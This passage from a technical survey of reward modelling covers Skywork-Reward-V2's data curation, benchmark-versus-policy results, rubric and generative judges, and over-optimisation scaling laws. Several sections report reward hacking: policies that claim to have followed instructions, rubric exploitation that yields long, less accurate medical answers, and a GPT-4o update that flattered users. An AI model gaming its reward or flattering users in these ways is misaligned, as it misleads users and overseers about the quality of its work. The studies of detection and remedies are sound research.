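For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, researchers at Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained ordinary scalar models on them. People first checked the labels of a small set of pairs. In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it ranked wrongly, and fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models then labelled these pairs, using the most similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. In a second stage, the team used reward models and language models to filter the remaining pairs without human help.

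The team tracked how curation affected the average score on reward-model benchmarks, using an early version of the data:

| Training data | Before the first round | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Curated by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Curated with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million pairs with their original labels brought almost no gain. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

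The benefit from flipping labels suggests that many public labels are backwards. When the team checked samples by hand, people agreed with 92% of the flipped labels and 86% of the unchanged ones. Gao and colleagues had found no benefit from flipping the labels of their hardest pairs, but they chose those pairs by training loss and didn't ask a separate judge which labels were wrong.

Human labels helped mainly when the labellers could check facts. In a smaller experiment, the team started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0 and added pairs that people had curated in three ways. Labellers who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference between the team's data subsets. Showing them notes on the task and what to look for raised it by 1.1 points, and a full protocol with search engines, code execution and other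 language models raised it by 3.2. Most of the benchmarks test for correct answers, though, so this result is little guide to collecting labels on matters of taste.

The human labelling was fairly cheap. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels and at most about $80,000, although some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay. The small commercial contract Lambert gives as an example cost about six times as much.

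Pooling datasets without cleaning them didn't help. A reward model trained on nearly all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, while one trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4. A dataset with a low average can still be the best for a particular benchmark. The reward model trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, averaged only 61.7, but it predicted human preferences on one of the benchmarks better than a model trained on any other dataset (69.4%).

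Combining datasets can work when their strengths differ. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on an earlier Skywork dataset, on Tulu 3's preference data, and on both. The Skywork data helped most with safety and with spotting off-topic answers, and the Tulu data helped with factual accuracy. Training on both gave the highest average score for every base model they tried.

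### The choice of base model

OpenAI found that the starting point for its reward model made little difference. More recent experiments disagree. When the Skywork team trained models of similar size on its curated data, the average over seven benchmarks ranged over ten points:

| Base model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 |

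Within the Llama family, size also mattered, with scores of 72.3 for 1 billion parameters, 77.1 for 3 billion and 85.8 for 8 billion.

However, the best base model depends on the training data. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues' reward models scored about the same whether built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (73.3) or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (72.8). The Skywork team's reward model on the same Qwen base scored only 67.2, despite its far larger curated dataset. Malik and colleagues reported the best of several training runs, which favours their models, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that the Skywork data suit every base model.

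A reward model also inherits skills from the post-training of the model it is built on. Qwen's instruction-tuned models are strong at maths, and the reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter version scored 71.6 on the maths part of RewardBench 2, while the best one that Malik and colleagues built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 69.9. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both come from the same pretrained Llama model, yet reward models built on Instruct scored about 4 points higher overall than those built on Tulu.

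Developers have usually trained reward models for a single pass through the data, partly because early efforts, such as OpenAI's, ran into overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass can help. With Tulu as the base model and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the average rose from 60.0 after one pass to 63.5 after two, then fell to 61.9 after three. With a learning rate about seven times as high, each extra pass lowered the average.

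### Benchmark scores and the finished policy

Developers choose reward models by their benchmark scores, hoping that a higher score means a better policy. RewardBench is a weak guide. The Skywork team compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 brought no consistent gain on newer benchmarks.

RewardBench 2 is harder. A reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions from real users, so the models under test are less likely to have seen them.

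To test whether RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The picked responses' average score on seven ordinary benchmarks, such as maths and coding tests, had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. They used a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger ones were so often right that which response was picked hardly mattered.

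They then ran PPO from the same SFT model with 17 different reward models. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and DPO on the Tulu preference data had raised that average to 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, data that include Tulu's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
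| Llama Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Across all 17 runs, these figures give a correlation of 0.72 between the benchmark score and the result of PPO. Without the three bad reward models, which Malik and colleagues trained on flipped labels, the correlation is −0.72. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking from 16 samples, yet PPO with it barely improved the policy.

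Malik and colleagues blame two kinds of mismatch. In the first, the reward model starts from a different base model than the policy. With the same preference data and training settings, a Llama-based reward model led to a policy score of 56.4, and two Tulu-based ones led to 59.5 and 60.3. In the second, the reward model hasn't been trained on prompts like those used in PPO, and this lowered the policy's score by 1 to 4 points. This finding supports Lambert's 2023 hypothesis that the prompts for reinforcement learning have to match those used to train the reward model.

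It is less clear why the base model should matter. One possible explanation is Razin and colleagues' theorem that a policy can learn slowly even from an accurate reward model if its responses receive scores that are too similar. Another is that the policy exploits errors in an unfamiliar reward model. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and the gap remained, but a stronger penalty would have tested this second explanation better.

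The Skywork team's own training runs, by contrast, found no such problem. The policy scores below are averages over four tests of open-ended chat:

| Reward model | Average on reward benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| 2024 Skywork model, Llama 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| 2024 Skywork model, Gemma 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
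| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

For both policies, higher reward model benchmark scores were associated with better results, even when the reward model and the policy came from different families. One reason may be that the team drew its reinforcement learning prompts from its own pool of preference data, so the new reward models were scoring prompts like those in their training data. The tests also differ, since language models grade open-ended chat while most of the Tulu benchmarks have checkable answers. A reward model might therefore move the policy toward a style that the graders score highly without making it more accurate.

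*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a newer test of whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences, predicts policy quality better than two rival tests, but still poorly. It reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, against at most 0.14 for its rivals. The coefficients are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models. With so few, even a correlation of 0.8 wouldn't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

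A very low benchmark score is good evidence that a reward model will fail, and a high score is a good reason to use the model for best-of-n sampling. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model and prompts instead of downloading the finished model.

### Generative and rubric models against scalar ones

Reasoning before judging helps most when the judge has to work out the answer. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones on hard questions. The Skywork team compared its scalar models with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025 that can spend more or less effort on a question:

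| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B scalar | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

Thinking longer added 20 points on reasoning questions but only 4.5 on knowledge questions, where it can't supply a missing fact. The scalar model was better on knowledge and slightly better on maths, at a small fraction of the cost.

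On general benchmarks, better data have so far mattered more than a newer design. DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter generative reward model from 2025, averages 70.8 on the four benchmarks where *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports its scores, or 72.8 when an added model helps select among its judgements. A scalar Skywork model of the same size from 2024 averages 72.3, and a scalar model with only 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the curated data, averages 76.6.

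The rubric models of autumn 2026 don't overturn this. STEP-GRM, built on Qwen3-8B, averages 81.5 on RewardBench and RM-Bench, the latter a test designed to catch judges that favour style over substance. Chen and colleagues present this as the best result in their comparison, but the scalar models they included date from 2024 or earlier. The Skywork team's scalar model on the same Qwen3-8B base averages 88.2. However, it was trained on 26 million pairs and STEP-GRM on about 35,000 examples, so the gap may be due to data and not design. No one has yet trained both designs on the same base and pairs at this scale.

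ReVeR's advantage is narrower but clearer. Liu and Wang compared it only with other generative and rubric models, but its scores can be set beside those of scalar models on some of the same benchmarks:

| Reward model | Precise instructions | Off-topic answers | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeR, 4B rubric model with tools | 55.0 | 69.6 | 64.4 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B scalar | 46.3 | 96.6 | 66.9 | 64.3 |
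| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B scalar | 66.3 | 98.4 | 76.6 | 75.5 |

The first two columns are parts of RewardBench 2, and the last two are parts of JudgeBench. At equal size, ReVeR is 9 points better on instructions such as word limits and forbidden letters, which its programs can check, and 27 points worse at spotting off-topic answers. The larger scalar model beats it everywhere. (ReVeR's base model is also newer, and Liu and Wang count ties as errors, so small differences mean little.)

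### Policies trained with the newer designs

Chen and colleagues used several reward models to choose pairs for DPO and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. The average in this table covers Arena-Hard and two versions of the AlpacaEval win rate:

| Source of the preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 51.3 | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| ArmoRM, scalar | 50.8 | 38.1 | 42.2 |
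| Checklists | 54.6 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Skywork, scalar | 55.1 | 41.5 | 47.1 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B | 52.9 | 41.3 | 47.1 |
| STEP-GRM, 4B | 53.3 | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| STEP-GRM, 8B | 56.6 | 42.1 | 48.8 |

The larger STEP-GRM beat the scalar Skywork model by 1.7 points on average, and the smaller one scored just below it. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a difference of this size is weak evidence. The checklist method from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) scored well below the Skywork model, although Chen and colleagues followed that paper's experimental set-up. Checklists might do better on tests of following precise instructions, which this comparison leaves out.

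Liu and Wang tested exactly that kind of task. They trained the same Qwen policy with four rubric models and measured it mostly on benchmarks where programs check whether a response followed its instructions:

| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Policy after DPO | Policy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B | 63.9 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | 66.3 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
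| ReVeR, before reinforcement learning | 68.1 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, after reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

ReVeR improved the policy by 3 to 4 points, roughly twice the largest improvement from any other model. Rubric-ARM was more accurate than Rubric-RM, yet GRPO with Rubric-ARM made the policy worse, partly because the policy learned to generate claims that it had followed the instructions. DPO with the same reward model did not make the policy worse. This agrees with Malik and colleagues' finding that benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning less well than the results of choosing among samples.

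Since programs do most of the checking in these tests, a bias shared by the training judge and the evaluating judge can't explain the gains. But ReVeR also uses programs to check such constraints, so the tests favour its particular strength. On Arena-Hard, which covers open-ended requests, ReVeR's policies gained at most about 3 points. Liu and Wang included no scalar reward model, so their results don't show whether ReVeR would beat a good one.

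### Supervising the judge's reasoning

A generative reward model may pick the winning response first and then fill in a rubric to match, which makes its verdict look better founded than it is. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct final verdicts, which does nothing to discourage this.

Chen and colleagues measured the problem with human feedback from HelpSteer3. They checked how well a judge's criteria matched the points that people had raised, and how often its verdict on a matching criterion agreed with theirs:

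| Training | Correct final verdict | Criteria match people's | Correct verdict on a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a larger model | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Then GRPO, rewarding only the final verdict | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Then GRPO with both extra signals (STEP-GRM) | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Rewarding the judge only for its final verdict made it more accurate overall but made its reasoning worse. STEP-GRM adds two training signals. The first rewards the judge for agreeing with a separate model that sees one criterion at a time, without the final verdict, and picks the better response on that criterion. The second reinforces the tokens in the judge's text to which the judge itself assigns a higher probability when given a good reference rubric. Removing the first signal lowered the accuracy of verdicts on single criteria by 9 points, and removing the second lowered the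 match with people's criteria by 6.5 points.

The grading is not fully independent. A Qwen3.5 model wrote the evaluations that STEP-GRM learned to imitate, and another Qwen3.5 model turned the human feedback into reference criteria and scored how well a judge's output matched them. A judge that had learned Qwen's way of phrasing criteria could score higher for that reason alone. The comparison between the two GRPO runs is less vulnerable to this, since both started from the same training to imitate Qwen.

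Liu and Wang found a similar trade-off in the model that writes ReVeR's rubrics. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding rubrics that led the judge to pick the right winner. Preference accuracy rose by 1 point, but agreement with expert-written rubrics, scored from 0 to 100, fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat prompts and from 46.3 to 38.1 on instruction-following prompts. Ties received no reward, so the model replaced yes-or-no rules, on which two responses often tie, with graded principles. It dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, in favour of general qualities such as accuracy.

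It isn't clear that this harms the policy. After the change, ReVeR's policies did half a point worse with DPO and almost a point better with GRPO. Chen and colleagues trained no policy with the judge that had learned only from final verdicts, so STEP-GRM's better policy could be due to sounder reasoning or just to more accurate verdicts.

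## Experiments on optimising a reward model too far

Benchmarks test a reward model on responses collected in advance. During training, a policy keeps generating new responses, including some that the reward model scores too highly, as ByteDance's team found. To find when over-optimisation begins, a developer would need people to judge the policy repeatedly during training, which is expensive.

### A large reward model in place of people

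Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by simulating the labellers. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and used the gold model only to evaluate the results.

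The gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well, with $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient in the RLHF objective.) Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than by derivation. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data for up to 1,000 samples, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

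For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on the number of samples:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Suppose $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.25$. The gain is then $d - 0.25d^2$, which peaks at $d = 2$, where the KL divergence is 4.

| Samples | KL | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
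| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these made-up coefficients, 16 samples already give 90% of the possible gain, so stopping well before the peak costs little.

The peak is harder to guess for reinforcement learning. It lies at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so the best KL divergence is about 55 if $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, and about 403 if it is four times $\beta$. In the experiments, PPO also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward. A KL limit that suits one method therefore doesn't show what limit would suit the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

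Independent, normally distributed noise added to the true reward can't explain the fall. Stronger selection on the proxy's score picks up more of this noise, but the true reward still rises. For the true reward to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the responses become more unusual. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues think this kind of failure caused most of the decline.

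### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies led to better gold scores and a slower decline. With PPO, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy size and only $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew, so a larger reward model could be optimised for longer more safely, but the early gains were no faster. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

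Proxy reward models of every size ranked pairs little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but more labels helped beyond that point. Training for four passes over the same labels did no better than training for one, while a single pass over four times as many labels did substantially better.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a pool of responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that

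$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of the pool that is relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is scarcer, data or KL, sets the limit. The proof implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. The absolute numbers mean little for a real model, because independent rewards leave a reward model no way to generalise from the responses it has seen.

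Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of labelled comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation. On that curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the returns might diminish faster if a developer labelled more responses to the same prompts.

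### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but policies trained with it deteriorate in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss stops falling once the gap between the two responses is wide enough. They tried each method at seven strengths of regularisation and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

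With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. Under weak regularisation, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. This supports the argument for giving the gap a fixed target.

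Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the formula's fit is weak evidence that the cause is the same. Rafailov and colleagues blame the freedom that these losses leave, which the three-response counterexample to DPO illustrated.

A developer would have had trouble noticing the decline, because for DPO and SLiC neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs had much relation to its win rate. The decline remained after correcting for length, so the policies were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries. However, people labelled the pairs while GPT-4 judged the results, so part of the decline could come from the policies learning labeller preferences that GPT-4 doesn't share.

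### Two ways to hack a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking when the reward comes from a list of explicit criteria rather than a single score. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong model to check the criteria. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the policy had newly been credited with meeting and calculated the share that all three judges rejected, which they call the exploitation rate.

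| Checker during training | Subject | Agreement with the three judges before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

The rate could rise without any new exploitation, because the checker's ordinary mistakes make up more of the new credits once a policy has made its real improvements. But the policy trained with the weak checker also got worse on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong checker was still improving at the end.

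Both checkers made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that an answer implied but did not state, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

Policies can also exploit the rubric itself. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong checker, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

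Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics cover. In their sample, about 90% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or other faults it should avoid. Listing every false or useless sentence that a medical answer could add is much harder than listing the facts a good one mentions. Even a more accurate checker can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. However, the evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the team trained only one model per setting.

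### Changing the rubric reward

Three teams have since tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The idea is that a shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion, such as a tidy summary that makes any answer look "well-organized", no longer raises the score every time.

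They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the checker and, every 20 steps, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to a separate benchmark. With the full rubric, GPT-4o-mini's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model kept climbing to 72%, while Claude's peaked at about 31% around step 240 and then fell. The table gives Claude's scores:

| Model and subject | Full rubric: peak | Full rubric: steps 400–600 | 50% dropout: peak | 50% dropout: steps 400–600 |
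|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline in most cases but never prevented it. It barely changed the peaks, and in every row the peak with the full rubric is higher than the late average with dropout. A developer who could recognise the best checkpoint would therefore gain more from stopping there than from adding dropout and training on. Dropping similarly worded criteria together worked better than dropping them independently. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

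Both of these judges grade by rubric, so the comparison can't reveal whether the answers also became bloated in ways the rubrics ignore. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, address that problem directly. They regard the usual rubric score as recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. Their reward, FORK, adds precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. With $R$ for recall and $P$ for precision, the simplest version is

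$$\text{reward} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. An answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 scores 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and used GPT-5.4 to grade the results. The last column gives how often GPT-5.4, without a rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

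| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length relative to the original | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 1.0 | – |
| Usual rubric score | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| The same, plus criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6 | 27.6 | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| Overall preference of a judge model | 27.5 | 47.5 | 1.5 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 1.5 | 68.0% |

Adding "be necessary" and "be correct" to the rubric hardly helped, probably because they were only two criteria among many. FORK reversed the damage and kept most of the extra content. But a judge model that compared each answer with one from the original model achieved nearly the same win rate. FORK's clearer advantage over that simpler reward is its recall, which is 5 points higher. The test also rewards the qualities FORK was built to improve, so a high win rate was likely if the training worked at all.

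*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, for repairing rubrics before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in the rubric, such as one that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

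The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Rewriting rubrics in response to ordinary answers instead of deliberately deceptive ones gave 72.8%, so the deceptive answers account for much of the gain. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, a more relevant result for reinforcement learning. Neither result shows whether quality still falls if training continues long enough.

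### Remedies for any reward model

The KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy stayed the same. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, although they warn that this could depend on their settings. The finding is compatible with HyPO's improvement on DPO, since HyPO also ended up closer to the reference policy.

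Early stopping seems to offer the most benefit for the least effort, as the dropout results suggest, but the developer has to know when to stop. The training reward can't be used to decide this because it keeps rising. Checking with a stronger judge works but costs more. *Rubric Dropout* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only at intervals because it cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They sample answers from the policy while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three judges' rubric score peaked. But the measure can't detect problems that the rubric misses. With the strong checker, the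 difference kept shrinking until the end of training on medical questions, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

Another remedy is to combine several reward models into an ensemble, on the theory that a bad response is less likely to score well with all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ensembles helped, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who concluded in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble can only cancel errors that its members don't share. Mahmoud's weak and strong checkers failed in much the same ways, which suggests that combining judge models would bring limited gains.

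Fresh labels attack the cause more directly, because they teach the reward model about the unusual responses that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to project the benefit. If a developer covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the final score rises by

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$$

With $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 1$, $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.25$ and $d = 10$, one stage gives a gain of 4.2 and four stages give 7.7. These gains are calculated rather than measured, and the calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It also leaves the losses from ordinary noise unchanged.

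Verifiable rewards replace the learned reward model where a program can check the answer, which may be why ByteDance's scores on such tasks never declined. But this protection covers only what the program checks.

### What a simulated judge can't show about people

A gold model labels a given pair the same way every time, whereas people contradict each other and sometimes themselves. Aouad and colleagues tested part of this difference by adding random noise that changed a third of the labels, and the curve kept its shape. But their noise was independent from pair to pair, unlike the biases that human labellers share.

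The gold model is also a neural network, often from the same family as the proxies. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may resemble one another in ways that make the simulation unrealistic. If the policy exploits a flaw that both models share, the gold score rises and the exploit counts as progress. A heavily optimised policy also writes text unlike anything the gold model was trained on, so some of the measured decline may come from the gold model wrongly scoring that text too low.

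Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid part of this difficulty by planting known biases in a judge model. Because they know in advance what the policy might exploit, they can identify when the exploitation starts. This is useful for testing detectors, but it can't reveal which biases people have.

The largest omission is the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues exclude it by design, since their simulation treats the gold score as both what labellers approve of and the true quality of an answer. A real policy can learn to make labellers approve of answers that don't serve them, as an update to GPT-4o did in 2025 when it began to flatter its users.

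The judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used agree with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. This is a reason to trust the judges on ordinary answers, but less reason to trust them on answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to produce answers that look good. A direct test would have experts compare answers from before and after a simulated peak, with enough time to check the facts.

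## Experiments comparing PPO with simpler methods

A developer who replaces PPO with DPO changes four things at once:

1. PPO trains on fresh samples from the current policy. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs.
2. PPO gets its scores from a separate reward model. DPO fits the policy to the labels directly.
3. PPO uses a policy-gradient update, which makes each sampled response more or less probable according to its score. DPO uses a classification loss on pairs.
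4. PPO has machinery of its own, chiefly the value network and the clipping rule.

Several methods have only some of these components, so experiments with them help show which components matter. In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy generates new responses, a reward model selects preferred and rejected ones, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. Online DPO does this at every training step. REINFORCE-style methods keep the policy-gradient update but have no value network.

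| Method | Fresh samples | Separate reward model | Policy-gradient update | PPO's machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | No | No | No | No |
| DPO on fixed pairs, with a reward model's probabilities as labels | No | Yes | No | No |
| Iterative or online DPO | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| REINFORCE-style methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clipping only |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

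In the last four rows, a mechanical check such as a unit test can take the place of the reward model.

### PPO against DPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues asked why DPO models often led academic benchmarks even though PPO had produced the best-known chatbots. Besides making their theoretical case against DPO, they trained models with both methods for dialogue, safety and programming, and PPO performed better in all three.

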